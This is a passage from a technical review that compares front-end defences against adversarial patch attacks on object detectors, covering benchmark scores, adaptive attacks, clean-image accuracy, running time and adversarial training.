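| PAD and NutNet | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The top three defences against hiding attacks also stopped nearly all of these attacks. Ad-YOLO did worse than no defence on five of the six detectors. Zheng and colleagues explain that it classifies the patch as a person. That explains why it doesn't remove the patch, but not why the scores rose, since an untouched patch should leave the result unchanged. SAC also did worse than no defence on three detectors, and Zmask and DIFFender raised SSD's score to about 12, although Zheng and colleagues write that only Ad-YOLO made matters worse.

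All these results come from one patch, which was made for YOLOv2 and had little effect on SSD or Mask R-CNN. Lin and colleagues used stronger appearing attacks, and SAC again gave almost no protection. On YOLOv2, the AP50 for false stop signs was 90.0 without a defence, 99.0 with SAC and 4.1 with NutNet. They also confirmed that ObjectSeeker can make appearing attacks easier. It raised the score for false stop signs from 80.6 to 98.7 on YOLOv3 and from 70.9 to 83.9 on DETR.

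### Why the best patch finder was not the best defence

NAPGuard located patches much more accurately than any other front-end, but NutNet, which was only average at locating them, had the highest mean AP50 and the lowest attack success rate. Overlap scores were a poor guide to protection. On AdvPatch, for example, SAC and NutNet had almost the same overlap, 20.92 and 20.80, but person AP50 was 52.37 with SAC and 72.32 with NutNet.

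Overlap counts every wrong pixel equally, but a pixel's effect on the detector depends on where it is. Suppose a patch has 1,000 pixels. A mask that covers 200 of them and nothing else has an overlap of 20%, and so does a mask that covers the whole patch and 4,000 pixels outside it. The first mask leaves most of the attack in place, while the second removes it completely but may harm detection, depending on whether the extra 4,000 pixels show the street or the person's head. A mask may also disable a patch without covering all of it, if it breaks up the pattern that affects the detector.

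NAPGuard's results also vary by attack, which its average doesn't show. Against T-SEA, which it was trained on, its overlap was 77.18 and it protected the detector better than NutNet, with an AP50 of 79.21 compared with 68.03. Against one version of AdvTexture, its overlap fell to 49.23 and its AP50 was 68.20, compared with 80.16 for NutNet. When NAPGuard misses a patch, it draws no box, so the patch reaches the detector intact, however accurate NAPGuard's boxes are on familiar patches.

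### Printed patches

Zheng and colleagues also photographed 30 printed patches with a phone, at distances of 3, 6 and 9 metres, five light levels and angles from −90 to 90 degrees. They took 540 frames, 18 per patch. The attacks weakened with distance, and the defences worked better in brighter light. Protection was worst when the patch was within 30 degrees of facing the camera, where AP was 30% to 50% lower than at other angles.

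Most defences that had done well on pasted patches also did well here, including LGS and NAPGuard. PAD was the exception, and did worse than several front-ends it had beaten on pasted patches. It still removed the patches, but it often misclassified people as patches and removed them too.

This seems to conflict with PAD's good results on printed patches in the tests by Jing and colleagues. But they had selected images in which the attacks worked relatively well, which leaves more room for a defence to help and makes occasional mistakes less visible. PAD's design may also explain the difference. Its image-quality clue is weaker for printed patches, so it has to rely more on how an area differs from its surroundings, and a person standing in front of a wall also differs from the surroundings.

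## Do front-ends hold against an attacker who knows them?

In nearly all of those tests, the attacker optimised the patch against the detector alone, so the optimisation didn't favour patches that the front-end would miss. A fair test needs an adaptive attack, which runs each patched image through the front-end and then the detector, and adjusts the patch to increase the detector's error.

The resulting score is only an upper limit on how well the defence would do against the best possible attack. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, warn that this limit can be very loose, so a model may appear robust and then fail against a stronger attack. This is a particular problem for front-ends because many contain steps that stop gradient attacks from working. Unless the tester deals with those steps, a defence can score well only because the attack was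 weak.

### Why a hard mask blocks the gradient

A gradient attack relies on computing how a small change in each pixel affects the detector's loss. SAC and PatchZero blank out a pixel when the segmenter's probability p that it belongs to a patch exceeds 0.5. Raising p from 0.60 to 0.61, for example, doesn't change the mask. The mask's slope with respect to p is zero everywhere except at 0.5, where the mask jumps and the slope is undefined.

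Take a single pixel with value x. The mask M is 1 if the front-end blanks out the pixel and 0 if it doesn't, so the detector receives x̂ = x(1 − M). By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss L is

$$\frac{dL}{dx}=\frac{dL}{d\hat x}\left[(1-M)-x\,\frac{dM}{dp}\,\frac{dp}{dx}\right]$$

The first term in the brackets is the pixel's direct effect on the detector, and the second is its effect through the mask. Suppose x is 0.8, p is 0.6 (so M is 1), dL/dx̂ is 2 and dp/dx is 0.5. Both terms in the brackets are zero, so the gradient gives the attack no direction in which to change the pixel. Yet lowering x to just under 0.6 would bring p below 0.5 and let the pixel through to the detector.

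Testers get around this with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), from *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018). The program keeps the real threshold when it computes the detector's output. Only when it computes gradients does it replace the threshold with a function that has a usable slope. For the pixel in the example, the common choices give very different results:

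| Treatment of the mask in the gradient | Slope dM/dp | Gradient for the pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Real threshold | 0 | 0 |
| Straight-through estimator | 1 | −0.8 |
| Sigmoid with a steepness of 10 | 1.97 | −1.57 |
| Whole front-end treated as if it changed nothing | – | 2 |

The straight-through estimator uses a slope of 1 for the mask with respect to p, whatever the value of p. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−10(p − 0.5))), is a smooth curve that is steep near the threshold and almost flat further away, so at p = 0.9 its slope is only 0.18. Both give a negative gradient, so darkening the pixel raises the loss by helping the pixel escape the mask.

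The crudest choice, in the last row, leaves the mask out of the gradient, so the gradient contains no information about how to avoid being masked. In the example, following it would make the pixel brighter, and the segmenter would become more certain that the pixel belongs to a patch.

Liu and colleagues tested SAC with the straight-through estimator, and Xu and colleagues tested PatchZero with a sigmoid. Xu and colleagues believe the sigmoid makes the stronger attack, but neither group compared the two on the same defence.

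A more complete approximation does not always make the attack stronger. SAC's shape completion searches for a suitable error threshold, and Liu and colleagues tried giving that search a substitute gradient too. On 200 xView images, this usually weakened the attack, by as much as 7.3 points of mAP, although the difference was about one point or less in the settings SAC uses. A smoother approximation of another step also weakened the attack. Liu and colleagues reported results for the strongest version they found.

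### How the first front-ends failed

Two early defences show how much a defence's success can depend on the attack. LGS darkens areas with large jumps in brightness. Digital watermarking, which Jamie Hayes introduced in 2018, measures how strongly each pixel affects the classifier's loss and masks dense groups of influential pixels.

Chiang, Ni and colleagues attacked both on ImageNet classifiers. The table gives accuracy under attack:

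| Defence and patch size | Attack ignores the defence | Attack includes the defence |
|---|---|---|
| LGS, 42 by 42 pixels | 78% | 14% |
| LGS, 60 by 60 pixels | 71% | 3% |
| Digital watermarking, 42 by 42 pixels | 56% | 13% |
| Digital watermarking, 60 by 60 pixels | 45% | 5% |

They used the same networks as the original papers and, like the original tests, allowed patches only in the corners of the image. They also came close to the published accuracy when the attack ignored the defence. The collapse in the last column must therefore come from the better attack, not from a faulty copy of the defence.

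Chiang, Ni and colleagues broke digital watermarking by computing gradients as if the defence changed nothing. For LGS, whose developers had claimed that it withstood BPDA, they computed gradients directly through the smoothing step instead of replacing the defence with an approximation. The smoothing step multiplies each pixel by a factor that depends on its neighbours. Other steps in LGS block the gradient, but enough of it gets through the smoothing for the attack to work. The developers' adaptive test missed this weakness because it did not use that gradient.

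LGS does no better in front of an object detector. On COCO, Liu and colleagues measured an mAP of 35.2 with LGS against non-adaptive patches and 15.9 against adaptive ones, barely above the undefended detector's 14.4.

### Two verdicts on SAC

SAC lost only one point of mAP on COCO when Liu and colleagues made their attack adaptive. Zheng and colleagues found in their benchmark that adaptive attacks bypass SAC easily. According to their supplement, they replicated the adaptive attack from the SAC paper, so the two results should agree. But other parts of the tests differed:

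| | Liu and colleagues | Zheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | made for one image and one position | universal |
| Placement | one per image, at random | one on every person |
| Images | COCO and xView, all classes | INRIA and COCO, people only |
| Segmenter | trained by the testers for each dataset | weights released with the original paper |

Liu and colleagues call their attack strictly stronger because an attacker who makes a new patch for every image can always reuse a universal one. The type of patch should therefore have favoured Zheng and colleagues' defence, not Liu and colleagues'. If universal patches get past SAC, an image-specific attack should find patches that are at least as effective. Either Liu and colleagues' optimiser missed such patches, in which case their score is too optimistic, or another difference matters more.

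The number of patches probably isn't the cause, even though shape completion works poorly with several patches. In the benchmark's non-adaptive test on YOLOv3, increasing the number of patches from one to three lowered person AP50 by about the same amount with SAC (from 61.92 to 57.33) as without a defence (from 32.20 to 27.14).

There is better evidence that the segmenter's training data was too narrow. The share of lost accuracy that a defence restores is its gain over the undefended detector divided by the total loss from the attack. In Liu and colleagues' tests on COCO, SAC restored 88% of the loss under the non-adaptive attack and 86% under the adaptive one. In front of the benchmark's Faster R-CNN, it restored only 38% on average, even though those attacks were not adaptive. SAC was therefore missing many patches that were not designed to evade it. Retraining on more varied patches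 helped it greatly, which also suggests that the released segmenter was trained on too few kinds of patch.

This explains SAC's low starting point in the benchmark, but not the further drop when the attack became adaptive. A segmenter trained on few kinds of patch may be easier for an adaptive attacker to evade. Repeating the adaptive attack on the retrained SAC would test this, but Zheng and colleagues report no such result.

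The exact segmenter weights could also have contributed to the disagreement. The segmenter scored only 18.7 in Liu and colleagues' adaptive test when it had neither self adversarial training nor shape completion, and Zheng and colleagues do not say which stage of training their weights came from. Neither paper offers evidence that the weights were a cause.

### The benchmark's ranking

Zheng and colleagues reused published adaptive attacks for five front-ends and designed their own for the others. They conclude that adaptive attacks can substantially bypass existing defences, but that some hold up better:

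| Front-end | How the attack took the defence into account | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | published attack | easily bypassed |
| Ad-YOLO, NAPGuard | added the patch detector's output to the loss | weakened |
| PAD | made the patch match its surroundings | largely unaffected |
| LGS | made the patch smoother | easily bypassed |
| Jedi, Zmask | published attacks | little affected |
| DIFFender | published attack | less affected than NutNet |
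| NutNet | published attack | more affected than DIFFender |

"Little affected" here means only that the score dropped slightly. Jedi, Zmask and DIFFender had the three lowest averages in the non-adaptive ranking, between 56 and 59, while NutNet averaged 76.53. So NutNet could lose many points to an adaptive attack and still protect the detector as well as DIFFender does.

Zheng and colleagues explain the stronger results in two ways. They attribute PAD's results to its complex segmentation model and its reliance on differences in meaning, which make the attack hard to optimise, and DIFFender's to the randomness of its diffusion model. For Jedi and Zmask, they argue that an attacker who suppresses the property these defences look for also weakens the patch. A better-designed attack may overcome an obstacle to optimisation, but if a patch needs a property to work, suppressing that property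 will still weaken it.

### Blocked and random gradients

Athalye and colleagues used the term "obfuscated gradients" for defences that appear robust because they deprive the attack of useful gradients. They showed that such defences for image classifiers often fail once the attacker works around this. LGS and digital watermarking later failed in the same way.

PAD may be another case. Zheng and colleagues never attacked the complete system with gradients because they could not compute them through its segmentation model, Segment Anything. They instead tested patches that had to resemble their surroundings. But Segment Anything only outlines regions in PAD, and a heat map determines which ones to remove. A tester could therefore attack the heat map using gradients that don't pass through Segment Anything.

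Requiring a patch to blend in also limits what the attacker can draw. If PAD did well against these patches, it may have found them, or they may have been too weak to do much damage. Testing the same patches on the undefended detector would distinguish the two explanations.

PAD also performed poorly on high-resolution street scenes. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* tested it against patches optimised against YOLOv2. Applying PAD raised the attack's success rate from 38.37 to 50.68 on KITTI and from 43.12 to 48.40 on A2D2, and lowered it only slightly on two other driving datasets. PAD often missed the patch or covered only a small part of it, and sometimes removed buildings behind pedestrians. If PAD cannot find the patch, an attacker does not need gradients through PAD to get past it.

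SAC has a similar weakness. *IAP* (2025) presents an attack on image classifiers that chooses the patch's position and pixel changes to make it hard to see. The attack optimises the patch on the undefended classifier, yet it succeeded 100% of the time against SAC. The next best attack in the comparison succeeded 11.6% of the time, and Brown and colleagues' conspicuous patch 2.7%. Liu and colleagues' own tests also found that SAC protects less well against faint patches, but the failure was much less severe. A faint patch is harder to print and photograph successfully, so the result matters most for digital attacks.

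DIFFender's randomness is also a weak reason for confidence. When a defence gives a different mask on each run, a single gradient may be misleading, but a tester can average the gradients from many runs. Attackers already average over positions, scales and scenes to make universal patches. Averaging makes the test slower, especially with a diffusion model, and the extra time may deter some attackers, but it does not show that no effective patch exists. Zheng and colleagues repeated the attack from DIFFender's own paper, so their result is only as reliable as that attack.

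### Properties that a patch needs

The argument for Jedi and Zmask is better because it concerns the patch rather than the attacker's method. It also explains why LGS fails. Attackers routinely smooth their patches to make them print well, and the smoothed patches still work. Zheng and colleagues therefore describe sharp differences between neighbouring pixels as a property of only some patches.

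How well a defense based on high entropy holds depends on how much of its effect a patch loses when the attacker lowers its entropy. Tarchoun and colleagues found that a low-entropy patch lost most of its effect, but they tested this on image classifiers rather than object detectors. Zmask looks for unusually strong activity inside the network, which seems more closely tied to what makes a patch harmful. An attacker may still be able to spread that activity over more of the network or keep it just below the level that triggers the mask.

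Zhang and colleagues measured this kind of trade-off for ASD, their defence based on contrast at several scales. One of their adaptive attacks limited the patch to a range of brightness so narrow that ASD should not detect it. The person AP50 of an ordinary Faster R-CNN was 96.21 on clean images, 36.99 with an unrestricted patch and no defence, and 58.78 with the low-contrast patch and ASD. Limiting the contrast reduced the damage by about 22 points, but the patch was still very harmful, even though it had less contrast than ordinary parts of the photographs.

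The same attack hardly worked against an adversarially trained detector with ASD, which scored 92.71. Patches apparently need strong contrast to fool that detector, and this contrast lets ASD find them. Because patches can need a property to fool one detector but not another, a front-end that relies on that property needs testing with each detector it is meant to protect.

The size of the pattern also matters. Tarchoun and colleagues assume a small patch in their argument for entropy, but an adversarial texture can cover a whole outfit. In Zhang and colleagues' adaptive tests, Jedi's AP50 was 64.40 against AdvPatch but only 2.30 against AdvTexture and 0.70 against AdvCaT. The last two scores are close to those with no defence. Jedi did well in the same group's non-adaptive test, but that test used videos of people in printed clothes rather than rendered people, so the adaptive attack may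 not account for all of the difference.

### A re-test from 2026

In their April 2026 paper, Zhang and colleagues also re-tested several older front-ends under one set of adaptive attacks, using universal patches and, for SAC and NAPGuard, the released weights. The next table compares their AdvPatch results with the benchmark's non-adaptive averages. Both are for Faster R-CNN and show the share of lost accuracy that each front-end restored. A negative share means the detector did worse with the defence than without it.

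| Front-end | Non-adaptive, Zheng and colleagues | Adaptive, Zhang and colleagues | Gradient used in the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LGS | 68% | −21% | computed through the front-end |
| NAPGuard | 78% | 17% | extra loss term for the patch detector |
| SAC | 38% | 35% | front-end treated as if it changed nothing |
| Jedi | 43% | 46% | front-end treated as if it changed nothing |

LGS and NAPGuard lost nearly all of their benefit against attacks that had information about how to avoid detection. SAC and Jedi lost almost none, but Zhang and colleagues attacked both using the crude substitute that leaves the mask out of the gradient. The columns are not a controlled comparison, because the benchmark averages eight attacks and uses a modified LGS.

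These results are probably weak evidence of how well either defence resists a well-designed adaptive attack, although they appear to support Zheng and colleagues' view of Jedi and contradict their view of SAC. SAC's 35% seems to arise because the attack never learned to avoid the segmenter and the segmenter misses many universal patches anyway. Jedi's 46% might reflect a property that patches need to work, or only a weak test.

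*PBCAT* reports very similar adaptive scores for SAC, Jedi and NAPGuard, and a score of 38.5 for PatchZero, hardly better than the 37.3 with no defence. Xu and colleagues had found that PatchZero kept most of its benefit in their own adaptive test. But they had trained its segmenter on the same kind of attack they used in the test, so the test did not measure resistance to an unfamiliar attack.

### What a convincing test would report

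Zhang and colleagues' tests of their own defence are a better model than their tests of the others. They attacked ASD in three ways and used the lowest score as the result:

| Person AP50 under AdvPatch | ASD, ordinary detector | ASD, adversarially trained detector |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients through the whole system | 71.68 | 90.04 |
| Extra loss term that penalises contrast | 71.85 | 88.00 |
| Patch limited to low contrast | 58.78 | 92.71 |

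The obvious adaptive attack is to compute gradients through the whole system, but testing with it alone would have overstated the ordinary detector's score by almost 13 points. The most damaging attack also differed between the two detectors, so a tester can't choose one in advance and use it for every detector.

A convincing report would add several checks:

- The tester first reproduces the defence's published non-adaptive score, as Chiang, Ni and colleagues did, to show that the copy works.
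- The adaptive patches also run against the undefended detector, which reveals whether the front-end stopped them or they were weak from the start.
- The attack continues until more steps no longer lower the score. For a defence with random steps, the tester averages gradients over repeated runs.
- At least one attack uses no gradients and relies only on the system's outputs. If it does more damage than the gradient attack, the gradients were faulty.
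- Some attacks use patches unlike those on which the developers trained the front-end, because an attacker can choose any pattern.

None of the adaptive tests in this section was reported with all of these checks. The second check would be the easiest to add to the benchmark, since Zheng and colleagues already have the adaptive patches and the undefended detectors. It would also help most in interpreting PAD's result.

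## What removing patches costs in accuracy and time

A front-end processes every image, and in most settings few contain a patch. Even a front-end that withstood adaptive attacks would be a poor choice if it damaged ordinary images or slowed the detector too much. Developers often say theirs doesn't affect ordinary images. Liu and colleagues, for example, report no loss of accuracy on clean images with SAC.

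### Accuracy on clean images

Zheng and colleagues tested this claim by running nine front-ends on photographs without patches. The table gives person AP50 as an average over all 11 detectors and separately for three of them.

| Front-end | Average | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv7 | Deformable DETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.70 | 96.92 | 95.58 | 92.23 |
| SAC | 92.70 | 96.92 | 95.58 | 92.23 |
| Ad-YOLO | 92.69 | 96.92 | 95.58 | 92.20 |
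| NAPGuard | 92.68 | 96.92 | 95.58 | 92.10 |
| PAD | 91.41 | 96.81 | 90.58 | 89.82 |
| Zmask | 90.99 | 95.55 | 93.40 | 90.55 |
| NutNet | 89.41 | 95.56 | 87.20 | 86.25 |
| Jedi | 87.86 | 93.51 | 92.32 | 84.71 |
| LGS | 86.64 | 92.84 | 88.97 | 83.77 |
| DIFFender | 86.55 | 94.79 | 84.26 | 76.31 |

The claim holds for the three front-ends trained on example patches, because they respond to particular patterns that rarely occur in ordinary photographs. The other six look for more general signs of a patch, which can also appear in ordinary scenes. Zheng and colleagues found that NutNet and LGS tend to mistake background for patches. Jedi has similar trouble with complex textures.

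SAC's perfect score of 92.70 is limited evidence in its favor, because a front-end that never flagged anything would score the same. SAC missed almost all of the GAN-made patches in the same benchmark. The Ad-YOLO figure omits a loss in accuracy, because the benchmark used Ad-YOLO only to produce masks for other detectors. The original method retrains the detector itself, which lowered clean person AP on INRIA by 1.2 points. NAPGuard is the best evidence that a front-end can be both effective and harmless, although its training photographs probably included some of the benchmark's scenes.

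The loss of accuracy also depends on the detector. PAD computes its mask from the image alone, so all 11 detectors received the same masked photographs. Yet PAD lowered Faster R-CNN's score by only 0.1 points and YOLOv7's by 5 points. Masking evidently harms some detectors much more than others. This may also explain why NutNet lowered YOLOv7's average score under attack, since it had already lowered that detector's score on clean images by more than 8 points.

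Whether such a loss is acceptable depends on how common attacks are. If a front-end loses c points on clean images and gains g points on attacked ones, it breaks even when the share of attacked images is

$$p=\frac{c}{c+g}$$

With the benchmark's averages, p is about 3% for PAD, 7% for NutNet and 19% for DIFFender. These figures are rough, because average precision over a mixed set of images is not exactly the average of the separate scores. An operator may also care much more about missing an attacker than about missing someone else. But if only one image in a thousand contained a patch, any of the three defenses would make person detection worse overall.

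### Damage that the score does not show

The benchmark's clean score covers only people, so a mask over a car or a road sign doesn't lower it. In *False Positives Matter*, Jing and colleagues measured false masks directly, using INRIA photographs with patches on the people. They counted an image as damaged if the wrongly masked area was more than a tenth as large as the correctly masked area. The results for a naturalistic flower patch were:

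| Front-end | Patches found | Share of masked pixels that were wrong | Damaged images |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 4.1% | 3.4% | 5.9% |
| Jedi | 5.2% | 80.1% | 14.6% |
| PAD | 55.2% | 61.5% | 87.5% |
| NutNet | 85.4% | 63.6% | 99.7% |
| SATED | 84.8% | 1.4% | 1.0% |

Both PAD and NutNet removed more ordinary scenery than patch. In the same paper, neither lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP on clean INRIA photographs by more than 0.1 points, so a high clean score does not mean that a front-end removes only the patch.

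PatchZero seems to rarely mistake clean pixels for part of a patch, at least on images like those it trained on. Xu and colleagues report a false-positive rate of about 5 in a million on clean aerial photographs, or an average of one wrong pixel in every three images of 256 by 256 pixels.

### What perfect localization would achieve

A front-end that removes a patch can't recover what was behind it. Xiang and colleagues' threat model excludes patches that cover a whole object, since not even a human can detect something completely hidden. A patch that covers half an object poses a milder version of the same problem.

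The true-mask baseline estimates how much of a defence's remaining loss comes from this. Xu and colleagues gave the program the exact location of each patch and replaced it with the average colour. The detector's AP on Pascal VOC was then 43.0, compared with 49.2 on clean images. Because the true mask removes every adversarial pixel, this baseline doesn't depend on what the attacker put in the patch, so it can serve for both attacks on PatchZero:

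| | AP | Total loss | Loss with the true mask | Further loss from imperfect masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True mask | 43.0 | 6.2 | 6.2 | – |
| PatchZero, non-adaptive attack | 41.5 | 7.7 | 6.2 | 1.5 |
| PatchZero, adaptive attack | 35.1 | 14.1 | 6.2 | 7.9 |

Imperfect masks account for only about a fifth of the loss under the non-adaptive attack, so a better segmenter could add little there, but they account for more than half under the adaptive attack. Some of the 1.5 points may come from masking too much instead of too little, since PatchZero also lost 0.8 points on clean images.

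Some of the 6.2-point loss is avoidable. The attack's limit on pixel changes left part of the scene visible through the patch, and blanking out the patch removed that information. An opaque printed patch already hides the scene behind it, so blanking it out would remove nothing useful. The blank area may also confuse a detector that wasn't trained on images with such areas. The true-mask baseline is therefore the best result for only one way of filling the masked area, and a better fill or a detector trained on blanked-out images could exceed it.

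The loss of accuracy also varies with the patch's size and position. In Xu and colleagues' classification tests, removing patches with the true mask lowered accuracy by at most 0.3 points on ImageNet, where patches covered 2% of the image, and by more than 5 points on aerial photographs, where they covered 9%. Removing a patch from an empty corner may not lower accuracy at all. When Jing and colleagues tested PAD against DPatch in the top-left corner, Faster R-CNN scored as well as it did on clean images. Accuracy is harder to preserve when people carry the patches, as Lin and colleagues' test with plain grey squares showed.

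### Does it matter how the hole is filled?

Front-ends fill the removed area with black, grey, the dataset's average colour or an inpainted background. Zheng and colleagues compared black, mid-grey and inpainting for each of their nine front-ends. Black did better than grey, which is close to the average colour that PatchZero uses, and the results of inpainting varied between front-ends. They concluded that the fill has no substantial effect and that performance depends mostly on the defence itself.

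Jing and colleagues found a much larger effect with SATED. They kept its method of finding patches and changed only the fill. The scores match those they report for YOLOv8n:

| mAP by fill | OBJ | P1 | P2 | P3 | T-SEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 89.9 | 83.8 | 79.3 | 79.6 | 77.2 |
| Classical inpainting | 88.8 | 79.6 | 87.1 | 84.6 | 76.5 |
| Image generator | 91.4 | 90.6 | 92.6 | 91.8 | 80.8 |

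OBJ is a patch by Thys and colleagues, and P1 to P3 are naturalistic patches. The classical method, which extends the surrounding colours into the hole, did better than filling the hole with black on two patches and worse on three. The image generator did best on all five, averaging 7.5 points higher than the black fill.

The two findings are compatible if the fill matters only when the masks are good. Most of the benchmark's front-ends left part of the patch in place or removed parts of the scene, and a better fill can't remove what is left of the patch. SATED's masks are much more accurate, so the hole left by removal makes up more of the remaining problem. The generator may also help the detector by repainting a person's missing torso, which a black or grey fill can't do.

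Good inpainting can also reduce the damage from false masks. *DiffPAD* (2024) defends image classifiers by repainting the suspected patch with a diffusion model. On clean images, its false masks were small and the repainted pictures were almost identical to the originals.

### Training the detector to cope with holes

Fine-tuning the detector on images with blanked-out areas might be a remedy that needs less computation. It doesn't require generating attacks, so it takes no more computation than ordinary training. The closest test is on image classification, where *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) applies the idea to PatchCleanser, the certified defence that masks many parts of an image in turn.

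With two normally trained classifiers, PatchCleanser did slightly worse against real patches than no defence, because the classifiers misread the masked signs. Training them on masked images raised accuracy under attack from 72.8% to 80.9% for one classifier and from 74.6% to 85.7% for the other. The share of images with a certificate rose from under 5% to between 53% and 60%, but accuracy on clean images fell by 0.6 and 2.4 points.

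These gains may not carry over to detectors with a front-end. A sign fills most of its image and PatchCleanser masks every image many times, so a classifier that can't handle masks is especially disadvantaged. The patches were also non-adaptive, and each classifier was trained only once. For detectors, the nearest evidence comes from a version of APM in which Chiang and colleagues also trained the detector, but they used attacked images, not just masked ones. Fine-tuning would also lose one of the main advantages of a front-end, that it works with an existing detector.

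### Running time

Zheng and colleagues measured how long each front-end took per image. SAC was the fastest at 44 milliseconds, followed by Ad-YOLO at 62 and NutNet at 71. PAD took about 30 seconds.

Times from different tests are hard to compare. For SAC, *Embodied Active Defense* (2024) reports 26 milliseconds, *DiffPAD* reports 270 milliseconds, and *Don't Lag, RAG* (2025) reports 1.58 seconds, about 60 times the first figure. Much of the time in the last test was probably overhead unrelated to the defence, since even JPEG compression took 0.92 seconds. *Embodied Active Defense* also reports 12 milliseconds for PatchZero, and attributes the difference from SAC to image processing that SAC does on the CPU. The ranking of methods by speed is more consistent across tests. Front-ends with one small network are fast, and those that use diffusion models are slow. In *Don't Lag, RAG*, for example,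 DIFFender took 7.98 seconds, compared with 1.58 for SAC.

PAD takes 30 seconds partly because of how it was programmed. *RECLAIM* (2026), which presents a defence for robots that act on camera images, describes a faster version of PAD that processes the mutual-information calculations in batches. This cut that step from 8.3 seconds to 0.08 with identical output. The faster PAD still took 2.4 seconds per robot action, compared with 0.27 seconds without a defence. APEX took 6.3 seconds.

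Video at 25 frames per second allows 40 milliseconds per frame. By the benchmark's figures, SAC could process almost 23 frames per second and NutNet 14, excluding the detector's own time. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) considers about ten frames per second acceptable for spotting patch attacks, and found that most of the defences it tested could reach that rate. ObjectSeeker, which runs the detector repeatedly, needed more than 2 seconds per image.

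For a vehicle, the delay matters as much as the number of frames. A car at 50 kilometres per hour travels 1 metre in NutNet's 71 milliseconds, 34 metres in the accelerated PAD's 2.4 seconds and over 400 metres in the unaccelerated PAD's 30 seconds. At 30 seconds per frame, PAD would take 31 days to process one hour of recorded video.

A system can save time by running the full defence on only some frames. RECLAIM does this and averages 0.55 seconds per action. Most actions take 0.26 seconds, but a full check takes 5.9 seconds, and these figures imply that about one action in 20 includes a full check. This suits a slow robot arm better than a car. A surveillance camera could check one frame per second and track the patch in between, since a person usually stays in view for longer than that.

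### Can an attacker provoke false masks?

A front-end that blanks out anything resembling a patch gives an attacker another way to hide an object. The attacker could cover the object with a pattern that doesn't affect the detector but triggers the front-end, which then blanks out the object. No published study appears to have tested this deliberately.

Some front-ends could plausibly remove harmless parts of an image because of how they work. SAC's segmenter flags patch-like areas whether or not they are harmful. PAD removes a whole region once more than half of it looks suspicious. If the segmentation network outlines a person as one region, a coat with a busy pattern covering 60% of that region could cause PAD to remove the head and legs too. PAD removed people by mistake in the benchmark's trials with printed patches.

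Existing adaptive attacks provide little evidence about whether attackers can exploit false masks to hide objects. An attack that runs through the whole system could do this, since any missed object is a success for it, but testers report only the final score, not whether a mask hid the object. Zheng and colleagues instead designed their attacks on PAD and LGS to produce patches that these front-ends would overlook.

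Running the detector on both the original and the masked image, and keeping the boxes from both, would prevent a false mask from hiding an object that the detector detects in the original. ASD already combines boxes this way. The approach requires a second detector run for every image and, as with ASD, leaves false objects from the original image in the output.

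## Front-ends against adversarial training in the same test

One argument for adversarial training is that a detector without a front-end can't miss an object because of a false mask. Researchers disagree about whether adversarial training also protects better against patches. The benchmark by Zheng and colleagues doesn't compare the two approaches, because none of its 11 defences is an adversarially trained detector. The evidence comes from papers that introduce one kind of defence and compare it with the other.

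### Tests in which the front-end won

Liu et al., Xu et al. and Chiang et al. each adversarially trained a detector to compare with their own front-end. All attacks on the front-ends in the table are adaptive. The Pascal VOC row gives AP, which is stricter than the mAP in the other rows.

| Test | Clean, ordinary detector | Clean, adversarial training | Attacked, undefended | Attacked, adversarial training | Attacked, front-end |
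|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, COCO | 49.0 | 40.2 | 14.4 | 18.6 | 44.0 |
| SAC, xView | 27.2 | 22.2 | 5.3 | 7.2 | 22.1 |
| PatchZero, Pascal VOC | 49.2 | 47.7 | 6.5 | 16.8 | 35.1 |
| APM, COCO, 30 attack steps | 52.3 | 51.6 | 26.1 | 41.9 | 46.8 |
| APM, INRIA, 100 attack steps | 87.4 | 88.9 | 0.0 | 48.6 | 88.3 |

In SAC's COCO test, with patches of 100 by 100 pixels, adversarial training gained 4.2 points under attack but lost 8.8 on clean images. SAC gained 29.6 points under attack with no loss on clean images. By the break-even formula in the previous section, adversarial training would do more harm than good unless at least about two-thirds of all images contained a patch.

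A detector without a front-end needs only one score under attack, because an attack on the detector is already an attack on the whole system. That score should be compared with the front-ends' adaptive scores, since comparing it with their non-adaptive scores would be misleading. In Liu and colleagues' test, JPEG compression scored twice as high as adversarial training against non-adaptive patches, but slightly lower against adaptive ones. Xu and colleagues write that both of their comparison methods faced a much weaker attack than PatchZero did. This is true of JPEG compression, which scored 30.0, but the attack on the adversarially trained detector already targeted the whole system.

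Chiang and colleagues' INRIA test is the best controlled of these comparisons. They trained the same YOLOv3 detector on the same kind of attack, with and without MaskNet in front of it. Both versions trained on 30-step attacks, and the detector without MaskNet failed as the test attacks grew longer:

| mAP on INRIA by number of attack steps | 10 | 30 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 90.1 | 77.8 | 67.8 | 48.6 |
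| APM | 90.1 | 89.4 | 88.6 | 88.3 |

Training the detector on longer attacks didn't prevent it from failing, but the attacks needed more steps to make it fail. After training on 80-step attacks, it scored 97.6 against 100-step attacks but 67.2 against 200-step attacks. APM scored 86.1 at 100 steps and 84.2 at 200.

The score of 97.6 is suspicious because the same detector scored only 84.0 on clean images. Chiang and colleagues suspect that it had learned to use the patch to find people, since every person in the attacked training images wore one in the same relative position. Bayer and colleagues warn of a similar problem when too many training objects have patches. APM may have this problem too, because its mAP rose from 87.8 on clean images to 92.2 when people wore patches of random noise, even though a masked patch should give the detector nothing to recognise. PBCAT reduces the risk by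 leaving half the objects without a patch and varying the patch's position, so Chiang and colleagues' version of adversarial training was weaker than it needed to be.

On COCO, adversarial training took 5 hours and 40 minutes, compared with three days for APM. Chiang and colleagues explain that it tended to stop early with a pre-trained detector. Adversarial training adds no new components, but it can still increase the running time. The resulting detector took 3.0 seconds per image, compared with 0.2 for APM, because it proposed many more overlapping boxes, and removing the duplicates took 2.3 seconds.

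### PBCAT's test reverses the order

*PBCAT* compares front-ends with adversarial training on Faster R-CNN under adaptive attacks, using AdvPatch and the two clothing attacks. MTD and AdvOD train the detector against faint noise, without patches.

| Person AP50 | Clean INRIA | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
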